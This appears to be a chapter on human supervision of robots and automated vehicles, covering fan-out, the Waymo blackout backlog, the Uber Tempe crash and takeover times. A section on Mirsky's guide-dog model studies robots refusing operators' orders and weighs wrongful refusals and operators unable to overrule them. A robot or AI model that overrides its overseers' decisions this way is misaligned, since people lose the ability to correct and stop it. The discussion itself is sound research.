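| Average error in the 10-centimetre square | 2.4 centimetres | 4.1 centimetres |

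Almost three quarters of the time saved came from grasping. On average, the alerts also slowed people less when they used gaze, and people answered the alerts about equally well with both systems. However, He and colleagues compared gaze plus an autonomous arm with a joystick and no autonomy, so the results do not show how much gaze contributed. Choosing rocks with a mouse might have saved nearly as much time. The simulator also gave the arm the exact position of every rock, which a real robot would have to estimate.

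People placed rocks more precisely than the lunar arm did, but in the drilling tests on the mock-up façade, the construction robot was better than people at fine alignment. The difference probably arose from who could see and correct the last error. The construction robot measured the wall with a depth camera and adjusted the drill as it approached. The lunar arm went to the point where the operator had looked and released the rock 5 centimetres above it, without checking the result. A one-degree error in measuring her gaze shifts that point by about 1.7 centimetres at 1 metre. With the joystick, she could watch the rock and correct its position until she released it. He and colleagues suggest letting the operator take over the final placement when it has to be precise.

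### Whether a robot should refuse an order

An operator may unknowingly give an unsafe order, such as telling a robot to reverse when someone has stepped behind it. Mirsky argues that robots should sometimes refuse such orders, as guide dogs do. A guide dog learns to stay put when its handler, who cannot see an approaching car, tells it to cross.

Mirsky describes five steps, from earlier work with Peter Stone, that a robot would need to go through. For a robot that guides a blind person, they might run as follows:

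1. It keeps a standing goal, such as the person's safety.
2. It works out what she wants now, for example to reach the pharmacy.
3. It infers how she plans to get there.
4. It checks whether that plan conflicts with either goal.
5. If it does, the robot proposes another route, asks a question or, if necessary, refuses.

The third step goes beyond a safety monitor, which checks only whether the next movement would exceed a limit. The next turn may be safe but lead to a crossing the person cannot manage. A robot that detects this early can suggest another route, so it does not have to refuse to cross when they reach the kerb.

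One argument for letting operators overrule a robot is that the robot makes mistakes. Suppose operators order a robot to reverse 1,000 times, and someone is behind it on two of those occasions. If its detector notices the person both times and raises a false alarm 1% of the other times, the robot will refuse 12 orders, about ten of them wrongly. Those refusals are acceptable if the operator can resolve each false alarm by checking a camera for ten seconds, but not if she has no way to overrule the robot. She may also have a reason that the robot cannot detect, such as a rescuer's instruction to push through a curtain that looks like a wall.

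Mirsky acknowledges further difficulties. People can lose trust in a robot after a refusal that seems wrong to them, even if the refusal turns out well. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign, and someone could exploit a robot's ability to disobey to make it override its own safeguards.

To refuse an order well, a robot must know more than the operator about the hazard and understand her aim well enough to tell a mistake from a deliberate risk. Obeying a repeated order takes less judgement, but the robot still needs to know that the operator is entitled to give the order and has seen the danger. If her video froze before a person stepped behind the robot, repeating the order doesn't show that she knows the person is there. The robot could send her a current picture with the hazard marked and accept the order only after she responds to it. Waymo's cars go further and reject a suggested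 path if their sensors show that it is unsafe.

The danger of disobedience also depends on what the robot does instead of obeying. A robot that refuses to move can usually obey a minute later, much as a spacecraft in safe mode can resume its work. Refusing to stop is far more dangerous because the operator can no longer halt the robot when it makes other mistakes. Mirsky's scale of disobedience extends to a warehouse robot that breaks through a fence to carry explosives away from a fire. That robot would have to be right about the fire, the explosives and whoever was on the other side of the fence, and Mirsky notes that such deliberation is beyond current technology. She recommends starting with fully cooperative tasks and clearly defined limits.

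Final human authority can also rest with someone other than the operator. Mirsky would leave ultimate control with the people who design the robot, working within regulations. Chen and colleagues' construction robot already divides authority in this way. Its operator can stop it at any time, but she cannot make it press harder than a force limit that engineers set in advance.

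## One operator supervising many robots

An operator who shares control of one robot can give it all her attention, but if she supervises several, each robot has to operate without her while she helps the others. Researchers call the number of robots one person can keep working effectively *fan-out*.

### Neglect time and interaction time

Crandall and Goodrich say in *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* that ignoring a robot has much the same effect as a slow radio link. When the operator turns from one robot to another, she adds a delay to the first robot's control loop. A teleoperated robot fails almost as soon as she looks away, while one that follows waypoints can keep working for some time.

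Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, based a measure of fan-out on this idea. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. Then

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a robot works alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of the operator's time. While it works alone, she can help three other robots for 20 seconds each, and she returns just as the first one needs her again. The fan-out is 60/20 + 1 = 4.

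A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that designers could lengthen it by slowing the robot down, which would not get more work done. A robot that accepted instructions in formal logic might work alone for much longer, but writing the instructions could take all the time the operator saved.

The formula assumes that the robots need help one after another and that the operator always notices at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped this assumption by adding the time a robot spends waiting for her (WT):

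fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each robot in the example waits 10 seconds, the fan-out falls from four to three.

| | NT | IT | WT | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting | 60 s | 20 s | 0 s | 4 |
| Some waiting | 60 s | 20 s | 10 s | 3 |
| The robot works alone for twice as long | 120 s | 20 s | 10 s | 5 |
| The same, but the operator needs longer to catch up | 120 s | 40 s | 10 s | 3.4 |

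The last row shows why more capable robots may raise fan-out less than their designers expect. After two minutes away from a robot, the operator may first have to work out where it is and what it was doing.

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting in an experiment with 12 people, who each supervised four simulated military drones in two 30-minute sessions. Each person used one of four scheduling displays, which gave different amounts of help.

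| Why a drone was waiting | Average wait recorded |
|---|---|
| The operator was working on its problem | 81.5 seconds |
| The operator was busy with another drone | 35.0 seconds |
| The operator had not noticed that it needed her | 263.7 seconds |

Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. It fell by 36% even when the drones armed and fired their weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. People struggled most with a display that predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes. They became absorbed in improving the schedule and overlooked drones that needed them. The exact percentages are uncertain because only three people used each display, but unnoticed problems accounted for most of the waiting in both the easier and the harder sessions.

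### From eight robots to a hundred

In the simulations that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, one person controlled one to 12 aircraft or one to eight ground vehicles. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood studied people assigning goals to simulated robots in a search task. Performance levelled off at about eight robots, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), and Olsen and Wood expected this number to depend heavily on the task.

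Better displays have not raised the limit much for people who need to keep track of every robot. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave six professional drone pilots a headset that showed their drones moving through a miniature three-dimensional city. The pilots supervised up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings and could take over any one of them. They stayed aware of the whole situation with five to ten drones, but with more they mostly reacted to alerts.

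In November 2021, in the final exercise of a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, a single "swarm commander" in a virtual-reality headset directed about 100 small ground robots and drones through a mock town. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They estimated the commanders' workload from body measurements and a model of visual demands, and 3.2% of 12,181 estimates were in the overload range. The commanders often entered that range, but only briefly, and they still completed their missions.

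The commanders could manage so many robots because they directed them in groups. They chose a "play", as a quarterback does in American football, Oregon State University explains. For example, a commander could order surveillance of a building, and software would pick suitable drones nearby and replace any whose batteries ran low. If a command takes 20 seconds to give and then keeps ten robots working for 60 seconds, one operator can run four groups, or 40 robots. The robots cost only about $750 to $3,900 each, so the mission could go on if a few got stuck. The exercise shows that one person can direct 100 robots in groups, but not that one person could help 100 robots with separate problems. It also involved only the team's own two trained commanders.

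In *MOSAIC*, Oberacker, Richter and colleagues (2026) tested a team whose robots did need individual help. One operator supervised walking and wheeled robots that explored a Swiss quarry as if prospecting on the Moon. Water damage disabled one of the five robots before the final 40-minute run. The other four completed 14 of 17 measurements (82%).

Oberacker and colleagues report that the robots worked autonomously 86% of the time. If each robot needs the operator for the other 14%, the fan-out formula gives about seven robots (1/0.14). But the operator was already busy 78.2% of the time with four:

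| What the operator was doing | Share of the run |
|---|---|
| Steering robots by hand | 31.4% |
| Monitoring | 27.3% |
| Fixing faults | 19.5% |

The estimate of seven is too high because the autonomy figure leaves out monitoring. Oberacker and colleagues present 78.2% as a low workload, but Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Researchers at a second station also helped the operator by choosing the exact spots to measure. However, the robot that could detect rocks by itself was broken, and the operator had to do some of its work.

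The limit also depends on how suddenly the number of robots changes. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched short clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and reported the colour of one that vanished. Adding two or four drones from one clip to the next made little difference to their accuracy, but adding eight or more lowered it. Software could spot a missing drone, so the result may not carry over to solving robots' problems.

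### Ratios for delivery robots

Companies with robots on the street have reached higher ratios of robots to operators than most of the experiments. Rojas (2026) reports in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* that one operator in Seoul now supervises more than 20 of Baemin's sidewalk delivery robots, up from two or three at the start. Over two years, remote interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth of what they had been. This agrees with the fan-out formula, since one person should be able to supervise roughly eight times as many robots if each needs an eighth of the help. Eight times the original two or three is 16 to 24.

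The figure in the article's title is the share of distance the robots covered without help. The share of time may be lower, because a robot stuck at a kerb covers no distance while the operator frees it. With 20 robots, the operator can spend at most 5% of her time on each, on average.

According to Rojas, the American company Serve Robotics announced in December 2026 that new software had cut interventions by a third. If each intervention takes as long as before, one person could supervise about 50% more robots.

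### Waiting for a shared pool of operators

A company with a large fleet can let its robots share a pool of operators. Each request joins a queue, and a free operator answers it. The average workload in such a system can look very low. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates, from tests with single robots, that ten robot arms learning tasks such as handling a test tube would occupy one operator for between 8.5% and 30.8% of her time. But it adds that these averages do not limit how many robots might call at once or how long they might wait.

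Designers also have to choose whether the robots or the operators should do the waiting. In *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023), robot arms do the routine parts of a task and queue for a person to demonstrate the difficult parts. The designers wanted to keep this person busy, so they calculated the smallest number of arms that would do so:

number of arms ≥ 1 + (requests the person can handle per minute)/(requests each arm makes per minute)

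With the earlier figures, the person handles three requests a minute and each arm makes one, so she needs at least four arms to stay busy. Four is also the fan-out, the most robots she can serve without making any wait. A laboratory can add a fifth arm because a waiting arm does no harm, but a robotaxi company needs operators who are sometimes idle because a car waiting in traffic does harm.

Sharing requests among a large pool of agents can shorten waits. Suppose, using invented rates, that 70 agents serve 3,000 cars and take 30 seconds per request, so they can handle 140 requests a minute. If each car asks for help once every 30 minutes, the fleet sends 100 requests a minute and the agents are busy 71% of the time. If each agent had her own group of about 43 cars, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of 75 seconds, because some requests would overlap by chance. In a shared pool,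 the formulas give a wait for fewer than one request in 100.

The pool works this well only if the cars run into trouble independently. Suppose a single event makes every car request help once every ten minutes. The fleet then sends 300 requests a minute, and the backlog at first grows by 160 a minute. Growth slows as more cars wait, because waiting cars send no new requests. It stops when 1,600 cars are waiting, since the other 1,400 send the 140 requests a minute that the agents can handle. At that point, more than half the fleet is standing still, and each car waits about 11 minutes.

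One such hour in a 30-day month would raise average demand only from 100 to 100.3 requests a minute. A company that planned its staffing from the monthly average would miss the problem. It needs to know how many cars could send requests at the same time, and for how long.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But the requests for confirmation came in a "concentrated spike" and created a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

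The city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on the blackout on 2 March 2026. The Voice of San Francisco reported that a Waymo manager testified that the cars had coped well at first. By evening the cars were meeting more dark signals and sending more requests, which increasingly overloaded the system. PG&E's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic. Waymo eventually suspended its service, told the cars to park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

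Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that each lasted at least two minutes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes them as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so many cars must have stopped more than once.

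People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA. At least three cars got in the way of emergency crews, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo said the surge in requests from the cars had slowed the hotline too, so the city could not get through when it most needed cars moved.

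### Why the answers came late

The average rate of requests that day does not explain the backlog. Even if all 7,000 crossings and 1,593 stoppages had produced a request, that would be about 13 a minute over 11 hours. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at a time, and at 30 seconds per request they could handle about ten times as many. The requests must therefore have been very unevenly spread, taken much longer than 30 seconds, or reached only some of the agents. Traffic jams may also have led to many other kinds of requests.

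Waymo has not published the figures that would settle this. In January it cited trade secrets in refusing to give state regulators the number of stalled cars or a timeline, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The number of stoppages later became public, but at the March hearing the company declined to say how long cars had blocked traffic.

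The safety researcher Philip Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, Fortune reported. In his view, Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began having trouble. This fits Waymo's account, although the company also chose the software rule that made the cars request help.

Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, suggests that the way a company manages its queue can make a shortage of agents worse. Pictures from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If agents answer requests in the order they arrive, they may tell a car to go while the car in front of it is still waiting for an answer. By the time the road clears, the first answer may be out of date, and the car has to send another request. In the invented fleet, if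 half the answers expired this way, the 70 agents would solve only 70 problems a minute, so the backlog would keep growing even after demand fell back to the usual 100 requests a minute.

Smith presented this as speculation, before Waymo had explained the backlog. Two other possibilities were that the blackout had cut the cars' wireless links and that the cars had rejected the agents' suggestions. Waymo's account points to the queue, but Waymo did not say whether poor sorting of requests lengthened the delays.

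### What Waymo changed, and what happened next

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the blackout, it began sending its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. By March it could tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, and a company representative said the cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights, Wang reports. Waymo also told the hearing that it had set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first and had given its hotline staff more training.

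On at least two other occasions since then, many Waymo cars have blocked San Francisco streets at once. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens got stuck in heavy traffic, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that on 18 November several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets during a storm.

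Both events differed from the blackout. The July cars had trouble with traffic and empty batteries, and the November cars with water, none of which a quick answer from an agent would have removed. The software change for dark signals would not have helped either, because it deals with one cause that Waymo now knows about. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) notes that the cars keep meeting situations they are not prepared for as the company expands to more cities.

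### Ways to handle a surge

A company can add agents, reduce requests, or decide which requests to answer first. The table shows what each remedy would require in the invented fleet when 3,000 cars send 300 requests a minute and 70 agents can handle 140 a minute.

| Remedy | What it would take to keep up | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Spare staff | At least 150 agents | More than half have nothing to do on most days |
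| Wider authority for the cars | The cars settle 53% of the requests alone | Nobody catches a car's mistake before it acts |
| Orderly withdrawal | 1,600 cars leave the road | Passengers lose their rides |
| Priority rules | Cannot keep up, but urgent cases go first | The other cars wait longer |

Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who led the hearing, wanted Waymo to hire more staff and to be able to call in many more during emergencies. Extra agents are the most flexible remedy because they can deal with any kind of surprise. But they need training before they can answer difficult questions, so a company cannot recruit them once a blackout has started, though it could train other employees in advance and have them on call.

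Priority rules are easy to adopt and useful in any surge. Agents should help a car blocking a fire engine before one parked at the kerb, and the car at the front of a jam before those behind it. They could also save time by answering once for a whole group, as DARPA's swarm commanders did. For example, one agent could confirm that the lights at a junction are out, and every car that arrives in the next 15 minutes could use that answer. Each car would still have to find its own gap in the crossing traffic, and a wrong answer would affect every car that used it.

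Giving the cars wider authority eliminates the requests, and Waymo did this for dark signals, the traffic lights that have lost power. Whether this is safe depends on how often the agents had been correcting the cars. If agents had overruled one crossing in 1,000, cars crossing 7,000 dark signals in a day without asking would make about seven bad decisions. Waymo has the records to calculate the real rate but has not published it.

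Withdrawing cars works whatever the cause, if it starts early. A car already stuck in a jam cannot drive to a depot, and may need an agent's help even to park. Waymo told the hearing that it had not cancelled trips immediately during the blackout because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. It could have stopped accepting new passengers and let the current trips finish.

Waymo's response to the November storm was closer to an orderly withdrawal. Waymo said it had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. The reports describe several stuck cars, compared with hundreds in the blackout, but the two events differ too much to prove that withdrawing early reduced the number. Power cuts usually come without a forecast, but a company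 could set a trigger in advance, for example to stop accepting passengers in a district once the average wait for an agent passes one minute.

Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, which could cut the mobile network as well as the power. Agents then could not answer requests or order the cars to park, and the cars would have to clear the road making only the decisions they were already authorized to make on their own.

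## How well people monitor and take over

Most of the designs described so far depend on a person at some point to notice a fault, answer a question or take the controls. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how often and in what ways human supervisors fail, much as engineers do for a robot's parts. A supervisor may not be looking at the machine when it fails, may be looking but not understand what it is doing, or may accept its suggestion too readily.

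### The ironies of automation

Designers often automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that these designers still leave the operators every task they could not work out how to automate. These tasks tend to be rare and hard, and automation removes the routine work that would have prepared operators for them.

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants. An experienced plant operator can change a setting by hand with few movements, and the output goes smoothly to its new level, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer may have become a beginner again. She will also have to take over when something is wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. If the plant then responds oddly, she may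 not be able to tell whether the cause is the fault or her own clumsy correction.

An operator's knowledge of the plant fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act with much less knowledge of the plant's current state. Remote agents for robotaxis are in a similar position when they have to answer within seconds.

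Monitoring involves a contradiction, although it seems easier than taking over. Owners install a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, then ask a person to check its decisions. The operator cannot follow them in real time, so she can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it may not be good enough to assess the results either.

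Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose one of the pipeline robot's thrusters slowly clogs with weed. The computer drives the other thrusters harder, and the robot stays on course. The operator sees nothing wrong until those thrusters reach full power and the robot swings towards the pipe. She then has to take over a damaged vehicle that is already off course. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and to monitor for unusual changes even while they can still compensate for them.

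The paper is an argument with examples and contains few measurements of its own. Other researchers have since measured much of what it describes.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, Britain's Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could usefully search for submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank clock face in small steps, one a second. They had to press a key whenever it made a double step, which happened 12 times among about 1,800 ordinary steps in each half hour of a two-hour watch.

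Observers missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. When they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, the decline in detection largely disappeared.

Bainbridge cites this work for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens. The claim is somewhat stronger than Mackworth's results support, since his observers still caught nearly three quarters of the double steps in the second hour. But the double steps came every two and a half minutes on average, while the supervisor of a reliable robot may wait weeks for anything to detect. Bainbridge adds that making the supervisor keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

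Operators can miss problems when they have too much work, as well as when they have too little. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, operators became absorbed in their schedules and overlooked drones that needed help.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB reconstructed the crash from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator.

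She had placed her phone at the bottom of the centre console, and it was streaming a television show. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards it. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash happened on the next lap.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 miles an hour | Looks down |
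| 5.6 | Detects the woman by radar but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Comes out of a bend, 243 feet from the point of impact | Could have seen the woman if she had been watching the road |
| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency, but holds back from braking for one second | Still looking down |
| 1 | Still holds back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Has not yet reacted |
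| 0.02 | Gives up control | Starts to steer |

The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see her and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

Uber's engineers relied mainly on the operator's attention for protection in an emergency. They delayed hard braking by one second to avoid braking for false alarms and to give the operator time to act if the danger was real. After that second, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision, not merely to soften one. The alarm came far too late for anyone to respond.

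The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way of prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming its sensors worked ideally. Its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

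About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one. The second operator had taken notes on a laptop, and Uber considered one person enough after it installed a tablet that simplified the note-taking. The NTSB concluded that the staffing change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed someone who might have spotted a hazard or reminded her to watch the road.

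Uber's managers could review the camera recordings, but they seldom did, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even with so few reviews, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. They dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Uber therefore had evidence that operators did not always watch the road. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings.

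According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the operator failed to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. Streaming a show is a deliberate choice, unlike the lapses of Mackworth's observers, who were trying to pay attention. But the NTSB calls such long distraction a typical effect of complacency. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and research the NTSB cites shows that people get worse at detecting failures as failures become rarer.

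### Looking without understanding

A camera can show whether an operator is looking at the road, but not whether she understands what she sees. In a 1995 experiment, people did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. When the program failed and they had to decide alone, those with low situation awareness took longer. People who had relied on full automation had noticed the relevant facts about as well as the others, but understood less of what those facts meant for the task. The researchers thought this was most likely because these people had watched decisions instead of making them.

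A 2014 meta-analysis tested how general this pattern is by combining 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. It measured the relationship between automation and results with a rank correlation, which is +1 if more automation always goes with a higher result, −1 if always with a lower one, and 0 if there is no consistent trend. One of the experiments (Kaber, Onal and Endsley, 2000) used a simulated remote-controlled robot.

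| Measure | Experiments with data | Average correlation | Robot experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | +0.32 |
| Manual performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 | −0.41 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 | −0.78 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | −0.63 |

More automation generally helped while it worked and hurt after it failed. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two, so the effect on it is less consistent than the average suggests.

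The trade-off seemed sharpest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. For the pipeline robot, this would be the difference between marking a dark patch as possible damage and deciding what to do about it. In the six experiments that spanned this change, the correlation with manual performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two of the six measured that performance, and the same research group in Berlin ran both. The idea is plausible, because operators who choose the action themselves have to keep track of the situation, but it is not firmly established enough for a designer to rely on.

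These correlations also show only the direction of an effect, not whether a supervisor loses one second or one minute. Most of the participants were students, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should derive design principles from observing the complex ones.

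People who supervise many robots may lose understanding in a similar way. In the headset study, pilots mostly reacted to alerts once they had more than ten drones, but the study did not test what happens when the automation fails.

### Trusting the machine's suggestion

An operator with automation bias follows a machine's wrong advice, or overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied this in two experiments with aids that helped people supervise a simulated process. The most automated aid caused the most trouble when people had to return to manual work, but people trusted the aids too much regardless of how automated they were.

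In the second experiment, a failure of the aid affected people's later behaviour more than a run of correct advice did. Manzey and colleagues also found that some people who followed a wrong diagnosis had not checked all the readings that could have contradicted it. Others had checked them but dismissed the contradiction, or had looked at them without taking them in. Requiring operators to open every reading before approving a diagnosis would therefore prevent only some of these errors.

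Accepting advice without checking it is sometimes reasonable. Suppose the pipeline robot classifies 1,000 dark patches as weed or damage and gets 20 wrong. Checking each one for 30 seconds would take the operator more than eight hours, or 25 minutes for every error she could find. That is worthwhile if a missed crack could cause an oil spill, but not if the robot will photograph the same pipe again next week.

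Too little trust also causes problems. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the operators switched the process to manual on night shifts unless managers were present. She also cites an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the work.

### How long a takeover takes

Most measurements of takeovers come from people in automated cars or driving simulators. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, almost all of which used simulators. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025).

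Much of this range comes from differences in urgency. People took 0.87 seconds on average to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign, but almost 20 seconds when the car gave them a 60-second countdown. A long takeover time can mean that the driver was slow or that she saw no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues found that people also took over sooner if they were not holding a device or doing a visual task, and if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Age had no consistent effect.

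The time between the car's request and the moment it reaches its limit is the time budget. Liang and colleagues call whatever the driver does not use the takeover buffer:

takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time

The following averages come from a 2017 review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues cite.

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds | 1.86 seconds |
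| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds | 1.95 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 3.31 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds | 3.96 seconds |

Drivers respond sooner when they have less time, but they also tend to overreact and drive worse. In Liang and colleagues' review, takeover time ends with the driver's first deliberate action, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. A driver can therefore have a short takeover time even if the response is unsafe, such as swerving into the next lane without looking.

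Average takeover times also hide the slow drivers, who matter most for safety. Martens and Zhang (2020) note in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual times could be much longer than the means, and that collisions are outliers. In the studies that reported both figures, the mean was about 1.12 times the median, because a few slow drivers pulled it up. If takeover times follow a lognormal curve, a common shape for data skewed like this, then that ratio and a mean of 2.72 seconds imply that about one driver in 70 would need more than 7 seconds and about one in 600 more than 10. These shares would be larger in situations where the mean is higher.

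Takeovers in real cars can look faster. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases that four manufacturers reported. Those drivers were probably trained testers who expected trouble, so an ordinary owner watching a film could take much longer.

A remote operator has to do the same mental work, and the signal adds a delay. If she needs 2.72 seconds to take over and the signal's round trip takes half a second, a car at 30 miles an hour travels about 43 metres before it responds. At 2 miles an hour, the highest speed at which Tesla lets its remote operators take control, it travels less than 3 metres. The low speed limit therefore compensates for both slow takeovers and slow signals.

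### What the remedies achieve

Some of the most effective remedies are simple. Mackworth's half-hour rotation largely prevented the decline in attention, although it needs a second person. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over sooner after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual request.

Liang and colleagues report that earlier warnings lead to steadier takeovers and fewer accidents, but that very early ones add little safety. A driver may even take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Previous reviews judged less than 7 seconds of warning too short for a fully distracted driver and about 10 seconds adequate. A car can give that much notice before the end of a mapped area, but in Tempe, Uber's software identified the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the crash, so it could not have warned the operator in time.

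Attention monitoring follows Fitts's old advice to have machines monitor people. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sound a chime when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds and report it to the operator's supervisor. The NTSB considered this a crucial change, but nobody measured its effect. Uber had also brought back the second operator and cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 miles an hour, so a better safety record would not show which change had helped. The cameras also cannot help an operator who is looking at the road but does not understand what the car is doing.

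Intermediate levels of automation are meant to preserve that understanding, but the results are mixed. In Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people performed best in normal conditions when the machine carried out the actions, but they recovered worse when it failed. When the machine chose among the options, people had more situation awareness and less work, the opposite of what one would expect from the 1995 navigation experiment. Having the person and machine draw up the options together was worse than leaving this to either one. The 2014 meta-analysis found no degree of automation that brought the benefits without the drawbacks. Designers therefore can't assume that a level in the middle of the scale will be a good compromise.

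Bainbridge recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or else practise in a simulator. David Kaber tested a form of periodic manual work with 30 people in a 1996 dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*. The automation was on for 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 100% of the task. This share affected performance and situation awareness much less than the level of automation did, but it strongly affected how much work people felt they had. The laboratory sessions were short, and Bainbridge was concerned with skills that fade over months or years, so the experiment doesn't show whether regular practice preserves them.

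Designers can try to prevent misplaced trust by having the machine show how confident it is. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this in 2006 with 30 flight instructors who used an aid for handling aircraft icing. Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence had fewer stalls caused by ice than those who knew only its overall reliability, and they more often reversed a response that was not working. Such a display depends on accurate confidence estimates, which is a problem for robots that rely on overconfident language models.

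Explanations of an AI's advice have a weaker record of helping people. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, and did not make the person and AI together more accurate. These were desk tasks without time pressure, and a supervisor in a hurry would have even less time to find the flaw in a convincing explanation.

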